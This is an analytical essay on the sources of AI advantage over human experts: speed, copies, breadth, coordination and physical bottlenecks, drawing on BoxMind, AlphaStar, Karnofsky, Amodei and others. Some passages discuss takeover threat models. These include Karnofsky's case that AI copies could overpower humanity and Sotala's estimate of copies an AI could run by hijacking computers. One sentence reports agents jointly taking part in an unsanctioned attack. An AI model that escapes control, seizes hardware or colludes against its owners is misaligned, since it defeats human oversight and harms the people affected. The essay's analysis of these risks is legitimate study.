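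### A fast system that knows only boxing

*BoxMind* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese national boxing team used to prepare for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Because the system only analyses boxing, it is a useful test of whether speed requires breadth. It finds every punch in a video of a match and records the hand, the distance, the type of punch, the target and whether it landed cleanly. From these records it calculates 18 measures of a boxer's style, such as the share of punches thrown with the leading hand. A neural network then predicts the winner from both boxers' measures and an estimate of each boxer's standing learned from past results. The system also calculates how the predicted chance of winning would change if each measure rose slightly, and recommends the five changes that would raise it most.

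BoxMind's predictions were right for 69.8% of test matches, compared with 60.3% for the best conventional rating system. For Olympic matches, the figures were 87.5% and 75%. The Olympic percentages would fit a sample of just 16 matches, in which case BoxMind would have predicted 14 correctly and the rating system 12.

To test BoxMind's advice, Wang and colleagues compared it with the advice of four human experts on ten Olympic matches. Each expert said yes or no to each of 18 possible changes, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the majority, BoxMind scored 0.601 and the experts averaged 0.467. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). The researchers conclude from this that BoxMind is as proficient as the experts, but a sample this small could miss a real difference in either direction. The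 score also measures agreement with experts, which is only indirectly related to winning fights.

The comparison didn't measure speed, but it is easy to believe the claim that BoxMind works far faster than a coach. Its developers ran it on 651 matches, or 119 hours of video, which would take a coach three working weeks to watch once. Speed matters at a tournament, where coaches have little time between opponents.

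A narrow program like BoxMind can remove a limit on experts' time while giving advice that roughly matches theirs, but coaches had defined the punches it looks for, and boxers had to carry out its recommendations. Li Qian, who won gold in the women's 75 kg class, followed BoxMind's advice in training and raised her share of close- and mid-range punches from 28.5% to 39%. Her case alone can't show whether she would have won without that change.

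### Separating speed from skill in StarCraft

When a machine beats an expert, its speed can be hard to distinguish from its skill. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and fight with dozens of units at once in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, and critics said it won because it could control its units faster and more precisely than any person.

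DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed, but Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks that the program probably still won through speed, though its critics were too sure of this. In one game against the professional known as MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds were slower than his. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where every action counted. Professionals' bursts in combat usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, whereas AlphaStar's peak was never much below 500 in the games it won against MaNa. The program could also see the whole map without moving a camera.

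The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind tested publicly in 2019 had tighter limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and took about 110 milliseconds to respond. It still ranked above 99.8% of rated players. A version that had only learned to imitate human games ranked above 84%, and further training produced the rest of the improvement without loosening the limits. Vice reported that Dario Wünsch, a co-author of the paper and one of the professionals AlphaStar beat in 2018, said the 2019 version "doesn't feel superhuman".

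In a simplified version of the game, Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on actions. Tightening it made AlphaStar considerably worse, but loosening it also made AlphaStar worse. They suggest that with more actions available, the program learned fine control of units at the expense of varied strategies. If so, extra speed during training can hinder skill, much as Griffiths argued that human limits have forced people to learn good habits.

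Some players reject the distinction. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional wrote that being good at StarCraft means working out very quickly which actions are needed. This is a fair point about thinking speed, because a cap on actions limits how often the machine can act but still lets it choose each action faster than a person could. Even so, the 2019 results rule out the simplest explanation, that AlphaStar owed its rank to the sheer number of its clicks.

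AlphaStar could do nothing but play StarCraft. Like BoxMind, it is evidence that both speed and expert skill can exist without general reasoning.

### Parallel work, copies and shared memory

According to Bostrom, people can hold only four or five items in working memory at once. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power might work like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more considerations before it decides. For a task as well defined as the warehouse's schedule, this advantage doesn't require general reasoning.

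Copying software reduces the time it takes to produce an expert. A child needs two decades or more before doing skilled work, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise one to 18 in the United States. A copy of a program costs only the hardware to run it. Chess engines run on millions of phones and play equally well on phones of the same kind, though they can only play chess.

Sharing what one copy has learned is harder than copying. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Simple programs such as spam filters already do something like this. When an email provider's filter learns to recognise a new scam, every customer can be protected the same day, whereas a surgeon who discovers a better technique has to teach it to colleagues one at a time.

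Copies of a language model share only some of what they know. Every copy starts with the same weights, so they all have whatever the model learned in training. But what a copy finds out during a task is in its context, which other copies don't have. Its operator can pass the finding on as text, which the others must then read and interpret, much as human colleagues would, only faster. Or a developer can train it into the weights, which takes computation and may alter other behaviour. Bostrom notes that direct transfer of memories requires a standard format for them, and Sotala adds that a skill can be transferred on its own only to the extent that it can be separated from the rest of the mind.

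Software can also be edited, whereas people can't redesign their own brains. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Human researchers found those algorithms, so software can be improved without being able to reason. But software that improves itself does need to reason, because it has to understand its own design well enough to know which changes are sensible. Trial and error on thousands of copies could replace some of that understanding, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement and watch for damage that only appears later.

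Both authors also expect digital minds to benefit from new specialised modules, each built for a particular kind of problem, as human vision is. Bostrom contrasts these with the "clunky general-purpose cognition" people use to think about engineering or business strategy. This is almost the reverse of the claim that general reasoning frees AI from human limits, because both authors treat having to reason generally about everything as one of those limits and specialisation as the way to overcome it.

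### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky worked out how many in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity by weight of numbers, even if each system was no more capable than a skilled person. His figures are adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and describe a hypothetical system, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely could do. The calculation goes as follows:

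1. Training the system takes 10^30 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
3. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years.
5. Instead of one copy for 300 million years, the company could run 300 million copies for one year.

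That is over a thousand times Google's staff and around 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion.

Strictly, the result is an amount of work, 300 million copy-years, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. The hardware could run 300 million copies if training took a year, or 1.2 billion if a larger set of machines did it in three months.

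The answer is also only as reliable as the two figures in the division. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. He replies that using all her central figures would favour his conclusion, because they also imply more computation for training. Another uncertainty is *test-time compute*, the computation a trained system spends on a problem while answering it. Models made fewer mistakes on long tasks when they wrote out their reasoning first, but each extra token takes more computation. If a system needs long reasoning to match a human expert, the same hardware can run fewer copies.

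In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the "powerful AI" he is concerned about could run as millions of instances on the hardware used to train it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the number of instances matches the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027. He adds that the physical world, or other software, might respond too slowly for the instances to use all that speed.

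These figures come from Amodei's definition of the AI he is worried about, not from measurements of an existing system. He compares facing such a system to facing a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do.

Karnofsky's and Amodei's scenarios are closer than they look. If doubling a copy's speed doubles its running cost, then Karnofsky's hardware could run 300 million copies at human speed or 3 million at 100 times human speed, which is within Amodei's range. In practice, speed and number of copies won't trade off so exactly, because there is a limit to how much chips can speed up a single chain of thought. The choice between many copies and fast ones also affects what the system would be good at.

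### Running costs, scarce chips and coordination

At a 2021 price of about a dollar for 10^17 operations, Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years would cost $10 trillion, or about $32,000 each. Prices have been falling, and a company that already owns the hardware wouldn't pay this directly, but it would give up what the machines could otherwise earn, such as rental income or the value of training a successor. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, reasons that owners would keep adding copies until a new one earned no more than it cost to run. The number of copies then depends on how much profitable work there is, as well as on the hardware. Three hundred million new remote workers might run out of well-paid tasks quickly, especially where factories, clinical trials or regulators delay the use of their ideas.

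The supply of chips also limits growth. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which could bring their number into the billions. But someone must have the extra hardware and be willing to rent it out, while rival companies and governments want the same chips. A system acting without its owner's permission would have much less hardware. Sotala estimated that an AI that hijacked personal computers as successfully as the best criminals of the time could run about 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed computers a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012, and a mind that needed 10^13 operations a second. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, the number would be about 1,200.

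Organising the work is a separate problem. Some steps of a project have to wait for others, and the gain from adding workers is subject to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Sotala cites. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 99% of a project can be divided up, a thousand copies would finish it 91 times faster than one copy. Three hundred million copies would finish it only about 100 times faster, because the remaining 1% still has to be done in order. At that point, faster copies help more than additional ones, because running every copy ten times faster would speed up the whole project tenfold, including the part that can't be divided.

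Amdahl's law matters less when the aim is to do more work rather than to finish one job sooner. Sotala notes that extra processors often let people tackle a larger problem in the same time. A million copies could also work on a million unrelated problems, which is one of the arrangements Amodei describes. So having many copies helps most with work like testing drug candidates on a computer or searching software for security holes, and least with a single plan in which each decision depends on the last.

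Human organisations also lose effort to conflicts of interest. People in large groups have a reason to leave the work to others, since each person's contribution makes little difference to the result. Bostrom and Sotala think that copies with a common goal could avoid this. Someone would still have to divide up the tasks, combine the results and catch the mistakes, and a copy wouldn't know what the others had already tried just because they shared a goal. Large groups of agents can still act together, though not always as their owners intend. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one unsanctioned attack.

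### When every copy has the same flaw

Copying a program copies its mistakes along with its skills. If three doctors each miss 10% of fractures, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fracture only once in a thousand cases. But if a program can't recognise a certain kind of fracture, every copy will miss it, however many copies there are.

An opponent can exploit this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. Although the winning programs were not good at Go, they lured KataGo into serious blunders. Their method is simple enough that human experts can learn it and consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help.

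The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so even programs that aren't copies of each other can share a weakness. Human champions' weaknesses differ from one champion to the next, and a champion who loses to a trick will look out for it in the next game. KataGo's weights don't change between games, so whoever finds the trick can keep using it against every copy until the developers fix the program.

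The repair should be easy to distribute, since one corrected version of the software can replace all the others, but finding the correction is difficult. Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, has a program play against the attack until it learns to defend itself. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way.

DeepMind had tried to deal with this kind of problem while training AlphaStar. Some of the programs in its training league, which Vinyals and colleagues call "exploiters", existed only to find weaknesses in the main players so that those players would learn to correct them. AlphaStar's play became more robust as a result, at least against the other programs in DeepMind's tests. Its rank among human players is weaker evidence of robustness, because it played under anonymous accounts and opponents had little chance to study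 it and come back with a plan.

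## What breadth of reasoning adds

BoxMind and AlphaStar had speed and expert skill without general reasoning. Any further advantage that breadth gives AI over human experts must come from something such programs can't do. BoxMind could recommend more punches at close range, but it couldn't have detected that a boxer's new diet was slowing her down or adapted a tactic from fencing. A broad system might do either, and it might also find ways around its remaining limits.

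### Carrying a method from one field to another

The programmer's scheduling problem offers a well-known case of a borrowed method. When hot metal cools slowly, its atoms settle into an orderly, low-energy arrangement, whereas fast cooling traps defects. In 1983, researchers at IBM turned this into a way of searching for good solutions, called *simulated annealing*. Applied to the warehouse, it starts with any schedule and repeatedly swaps two jobs at random. It keeps every swap that reduces the total delay, and it also keeps some that make the schedule worse. A swap that adds *d* minutes survives with probability

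e^(−d/T)

where *T*, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on. At *T* = 10, the program accepts 37% of swaps that add ten minutes. At *T* = 1, it accepts about one in 22,000. The early tolerance lets the search escape from a mediocre schedule that no single swap would improve.

To apply simulated annealing to scheduling, someone had to see that a schedule's delay could be treated like a metal's energy. Language models seem to be good at this kind of matching. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an experiment by Sen and colleagues in which models outperformed people at picking the analogy with the right structure from several candidates. But picking an analogy from a list is easier than thinking of one. Contestants in optimisation competitions already use simulated annealing routinely, so knowing it gives an AI no advantage over them. Breadth helps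 only with methods that a rival hasn't learned or that nobody has yet brought over from another field.

### One system instead of a team

Suppose an elderly patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, on her cardiologist's advice, and another doctor prescribes the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. Someone has to consider the two prescriptions together to see the danger. A system with her whole record and knowledge of both fields could do this without anyone having to relay the information.

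Hospitals and firms address this by dividing the labour among specialists. Between them, the staff of a large hospital cover more of medicine than any doctor could learn, and pharmacists and simple software check for this kind of clash between drugs. So an AI can't beat a hospital merely by knowing many fields. Its advantage, if it has one, is that it needs less coordination.

That advantage can be put in numbers. Suppose a case has five parts, each in a different field, and a team needs four handovers to complete it. If specialists get each part right with probability *s*, and each handover conveys everything important with probability *r*, the team succeeds with probability

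s⁵ × r⁴

A single system that gets each of the five parts right with probability *g* succeeds with probability *g*⁵. If the specialists get each part right 98% of the time (*s*) and each handover works 95% of the time (*r*), the team succeeds 74% of the time. The single system can match that with *g* = 94%, so it can make three times as many mistakes per part as the specialists. If the team improves its handovers to 99.5%, the single system needs nearly 98%, which is almost the specialists' own accuracy.

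Handovers also take time. If the five parts need 20 hours of work in total and each of the four handovers adds a four-hour wait, the team takes 36 working hours, while the single system takes 20 working at the same speed. With 15-minute handovers, the team takes 21 hours.

This simple model leaves out the chance that the next specialist on a team will catch an earlier mistake. It also assumes that the whole case fits into one context. If the work has to be split among several copies of a model, they must pass their findings on as text, so the AI also has coordination problems.

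### Getting around a remaining limit

A language model may get a digit wrong when it multiplies two 20-digit numbers token by token. It can instead write a one-line program, run it and copy the exact answer. The model is no better at multiplication, but its weakness no longer affects the result. To do this, it has to know that it is prone to such mistakes and that a program isn't, and it needs permission to run code.

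Other limits are harder to get around. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and five other general systems on 34 visual abilities. Astra scored 26.4 at locating objects in satellite images, compared with 75.5 for a dedicated model. A general system could call a dedicated one as a tool and reason about what it finds. Rasheed and colleagues report that extra reasoning and specialist tools closed some of the gaps, but the benefit varied between abilities.

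### The argument that specialised systems win

If a general system does best by calling a specialist, the specialist may deserve the credit. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI should aim for specialised excellence rather than generality. They start by denying that people are general. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

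Goldfeder and colleagues' central premise is that resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks can put more into each than one that must cover everything. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm works best on every problem, and with *negative transfer*, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. They also cite natural selection, since organisms adapted to many environments rarely have the ideal traits for any one. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes by targeting that task alone. They doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

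Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He granted, though, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true but has little bearing on contests between AI and experts, because most possible problems have no pattern and interest no one, while law, medicine and engineering have a lot in common, including language, arithmetic and causal reasoning.

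The value of breadth depends mainly on how much the fields share. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) contains a theorem that, with a fixed training budget, favouring one ability holds back the others unless shared structure makes up for it. Theory alone can't show whether the shared structure is sufficient. Budgets also differ, and a general model with a thousand times the training may beat a specialist at its own task, even though that training is spread across many tasks.

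Goldfeder and colleagues also reply that many large models send each query to specialised parts of themselves. But a human rival would still face one system that works in every field. And if a general model's victories count as victories for specialisation whenever its parts are specialised, it is hard to see what result would count against the thesis.

### General and specialised models in the same field

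General models now beat specialised ones at some tasks. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, Astra scored 89.1 at detecting objects in images, compared with 78.4 for the dedicated detector. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, reports average scores of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four models specialised in science.

Averages like these don't isolate the effect of specialising. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that medical and general models also differ in generation, scale of training and overall capability, so a general model's lead doesn't show that medical training is ineffective. A fairer test compares the same model before and after specialist training. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, extra training in the field raised a small open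 model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with the 53.7% scored by Astra, a leading general model.

A model can also lose little breadth when it is specialized. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, did only slightly worse on general tests than the original models of the same size.

In medicine, the two most prominent comparisons disagree. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, found that general models did better than clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.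 The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. One reviewer of the first version thought flaws in the design undermined the study's conclusions, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points, and none of the three general models won more often than it lost. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it, and the questions came from its own users. On questions from an independent benchmark, the lead shrank to 14 points. Feng and colleagues note that the physicians' questions in the rival study came from an institution's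 ChatGPT service. So on real questions, each kind of system won when the questions came from its own users.

OpenEvidence is also specialised only compared with other software. The questions it answered came from 30 medical specialties, far more than any physician practises. So even if specialised AI beat general AI completely, human experts would still lose to a machine, and the claim would be wrong only in crediting general reasoning.

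### The venture tournament

Testing models on a task nobody built them for helps show what general reasoning does by itself. Victories in programming and mathematics are ambiguous because developers train leading models heavily on both. Predicting which start-ups will attract money is a better test, and Csaszar and colleagues held a tournament in it.

The researchers took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and they registered every prediction before the outcomes were known, so no model could have memorised the answers. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far.

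Each of 19 language models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, and ranked the projects by number of wins. The researchers recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and combined their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

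The score was Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of projects, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
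| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's score corresponds to a typical error of about six places, compared with nine for the best investor and twelve for a random ranking. The 19 models averaged 0.51, so the average model did slightly better than the best investor. The gap between Gemini and the managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but with only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.063).

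The managers did much better at finding the biggest successes. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor. Several of the models did about as well as the managers. But this measure depends mostly on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised over $900,000. Leaving either out of the top five limited the score to about two-thirds at most.

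### Breadth, tirelessness or a simple rule

Fatigue can't explain the managers' poor ranking, because each judged only three pairs. It might have affected the investors, who had 30 summaries to read, but nobody tested that.

Consistency is a more plausible explanation. A model applied the same standards to all 870 comparisons, whereas the managers' ranking combined brief judgments from hundreds of people with different standards. A narrow program would also be consistent, so this advantage wouldn't depend on breadth. But running four weaker models ten times each on a second set of projects hardly changed the average score.

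Csaszar and colleagues infer that foresight depends more on reasoning across fields than on recall. Models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, tended to make better predictions, while scores on a test of broad factual knowledge made no significant difference. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 19 models, many of them closely related, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

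The models may simply have favored physical products over apps and software, and this explanation is hard to rule out. The paper lists what every project raised, and physical products did far better. Ranking every physical product above every app or software project would have scored about 0.6. With a coin toss to order projects of the same kind, this rule would have put 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor managed. It is easy to find a good rule once the results are in, and nothing shows that the models used this one. But the rule also scores nearly 0.6 on the second set of 26 projects, where Gemini scored 0.63 and the best version of GPT-5 about 0.69. On both sets, this rule alone would have achieved most of what the best models did.

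The tournament therefore shows that general models can beat experienced people at a task the models weren't built for. No specialised forecaster took part, the obvious choice being a statistical model trained on past Kickstarter campaigns, so we can't tell whether the general models needed their breadth to win. Csaszar and colleagues point out that money raised is only a partial measure of a venture's success, and that no competitor reacted to the forecasts, as rivals would in most business strategy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

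### Superhuman in one field and unreliable in the next

A general system that succeeds at one unfamiliar task may not do as well at the next. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people. The scores that Rasheed and colleagues collected for Astra fit this description.

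| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from images | 92.5 | none | 78.7 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Understanding medical images | 86.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

Each row uses different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The two medical rows are the most striking, because someone who had watched Astra interpret chest X-rays might well trust it with a tissue sample, where it does far worse than people. It often found the right structures under the microscope but had trouble telling one type from another.

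Human experts are uneven too. A radiologist may be bad at pathology, but she knows this and sends the sample to a colleague. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that AI's weaknesses are often local and hard to predict, and that a small change in wording can turn a good answer into a bad one. A model that is very good on average can therefore be difficult to use, because its users don't know when to check it.

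A second general model may not make up for the first one's gaps. A hospital's specialists do this for one another much better. All six systems that Rasheed and colleagues tested scored below 24 on microscopy and pathology. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise found that six AI systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with larger differences between abilities than between systems.

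One weak field can cancel the advantage of needing less coordination. In the earlier five-part case, if the single system gets four parts right 98% of the time but the pathology only 60%, its chance of success falls to 55%, well below the team's 74%. If it detects the weakness and hands the pathology to a specialist, which adds two handovers that are each 95% reliable, it succeeds 82% of the time and beats the team. Much of the value of breadth therefore depends on whether a system can detect its own weaknesses.

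The weak spots also change, so a list of what AI can't do soon goes out of date. Astra, for example, led the next-best general system by 12 points in three-dimensional reasoning and by 27 in tracing objects through video. But at any given time, a general system isn't necessarily free of experts' limits in every field. How much this matters in a contest depends on who chooses the field. An attacker can stick to the fields in which its AI is strongest, while a hospital laboratory has to examine whatever samples arrive, including the kinds its AI gets wrong.

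## Physical constraints and ways around them

An AI that classified every tissue sample correctly would still need someone to take the sample, slice it and put it under a microscope. The physical world imposes at least four different constraints, although people often discuss it as a single obstacle that a clever enough system either can or can't get past. Some of these constraints limit people as much as machines.

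### Four constraints and whom they bind

Having no body is a problem only for AI. A language model on a server can't hold a pipette, however well it understands the experiment. The right equipment can remove this constraint, at least for particular jobs. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a powerful AI that exists only on computers but can operate robots and laboratory equipment, order materials and give people instructions.

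A slow or clumsy body is a different problem, and people have it too. A goalkeeper may know exactly where a penalty is going and still not reach it. Robots have mostly been worse than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, put the general dexterity of that year's robots at about that of an extremely drunk person, but said they were improving rapidly.

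AI also depends on chips and electricity, so it stops in a power cut, when a human programmer could carry on with pencil and paper. But the programmer needs food, sleep and good health. An operator can restore an AI from a backup on another machine, which makes it harder to lose permanently than a person, as long as someone keeps supplying the machines.

Finally, everyone has to wait for physical processes. Bacteria grow no faster for a machine than for a biologist, and the same is true of concrete setting or a ship crossing the Pacific. In a contest, a wait that both sides share doesn't directly favour either, but it reduces the advantage of thinking faster. A simple formula gives the size of that effect.

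### How much faster thinking speeds up a project

A *bottleneck* is the slowest necessary step of a process, which caps the gain from speeding up the other steps. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking in place of the work that many copies can share.

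Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to improve an enzyme, 90 for thinking and 10 for growing cells. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 90 days to 0.9, but the cells still take 10 days to grow, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9.2 times faster. If thinking and growing cells had each taken 50 days, the project would take 50.5 days with the AI, about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
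|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The warehouse schedule belongs near the top of the table because a computer can test a schedule without moving any parcels, while a trial of a drug that takes years to work belongs near the bottom. The same system could therefore look vastly superhuman at one job and barely useful at another. For a project that is half physical, it makes little difference where the AI's thinking speed falls in Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times a person's.

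The formula assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. In practice, a biologist plans the next experiment while the cells grow, and speeding up that planning saves no time. So *p* should include only the thinking that delays the project, which may be much less than the total time a scientist spends thinking.

A small speed-up can still be enough to win. If two companies are racing for a patent, the one that finishes in half the time gets it, and would gain nothing more by finishing in a hundredth of the time. In a long struggle, where each side can respond to the other's moves, being twice as fast is much less decisive.

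### Amodei's list of limits

Amodei's essay treats intelligence the way economists treat labour or capital, as one input that may or may not be in short supply. For example, an air force with no planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what would be in short supply if intelligence were plentiful, and lists five things.

Amodei lists five constraints on what even a very powerful AI could do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells, animals and hardware take a certain amount of time, and often have to be done in sequence because each depends on the last. The second is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity, since even a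 very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical law, which limits how fast signals travel and how little energy a computation can use.

Only some of these constraints are physical in the ordinary sense, and nearly all of them apply to human experts as well. Chaos and the speed of light, for example, limit both an AI and its human rival. The exception is constraints imposed by humans, which can work against an AI in particular. A hospital may let a surgeon decide on an operation but require a doctor's signature before it acts on a program's advice.

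Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, and intelligence to then find more and more ways around all of them except physical law. For example, a new technique might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that nobody could confidently rule out ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. Amodei largely agrees, so the disagreement is over how soon such workarounds will arrive and how much difference they will make.

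Amodei's best evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks that enough additional talent could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. The delay seems to have come from a lack of ideas rather than equipment. Amodei also points out that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill plays a part.

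The argument is reasonable but has a gap. The path to a discovery looks shorter in hindsight, and researchers who have had one great success get better laboratories and more money for the next. If those resources explain part of their record, adding intelligence alone would achieve less than Amodei expects.

### Reducing the physical work

The formula holds physical work constant, but better reasoning might also reduce the amount of it. If physical work becomes *m* times faster, the speed-up is

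1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

In the project that is half thinking and half physical work, making the thinking 100 times faster speeds up the whole project 1.98 times. Making the thinking another ten times faster raises that only to 1.998. Halving the time for the physical work instead raises it to 3.9, and cutting that time to a fifth raises it to 9.5. Once thinking is this fast, it is worth doing more of it to reduce the physical work.

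Choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 64 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 32 tests on average. If the compounds can be mixed without interfering with each other, a laboratory can test half of them together, keep whichever half must contain the right one, and repeat, finding it in six tests. Simulation can save even more experiments by replacing them with calculations, but only where the simulation is accurate, and checking that takes real experiments.

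Parallel laboratories produce more results per month but don't shorten any single experiment. If a treatment's effects appear after five years, the trial takes five years whether it has a hundred patients or a hundred thousand. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them all at once. Someone would still have to build, staff and pay for the laboratories.

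*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic than Amodei, arguing that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It measures AI research by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computation each system needed was falling tenfold a year and the available computing power was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than ever before.

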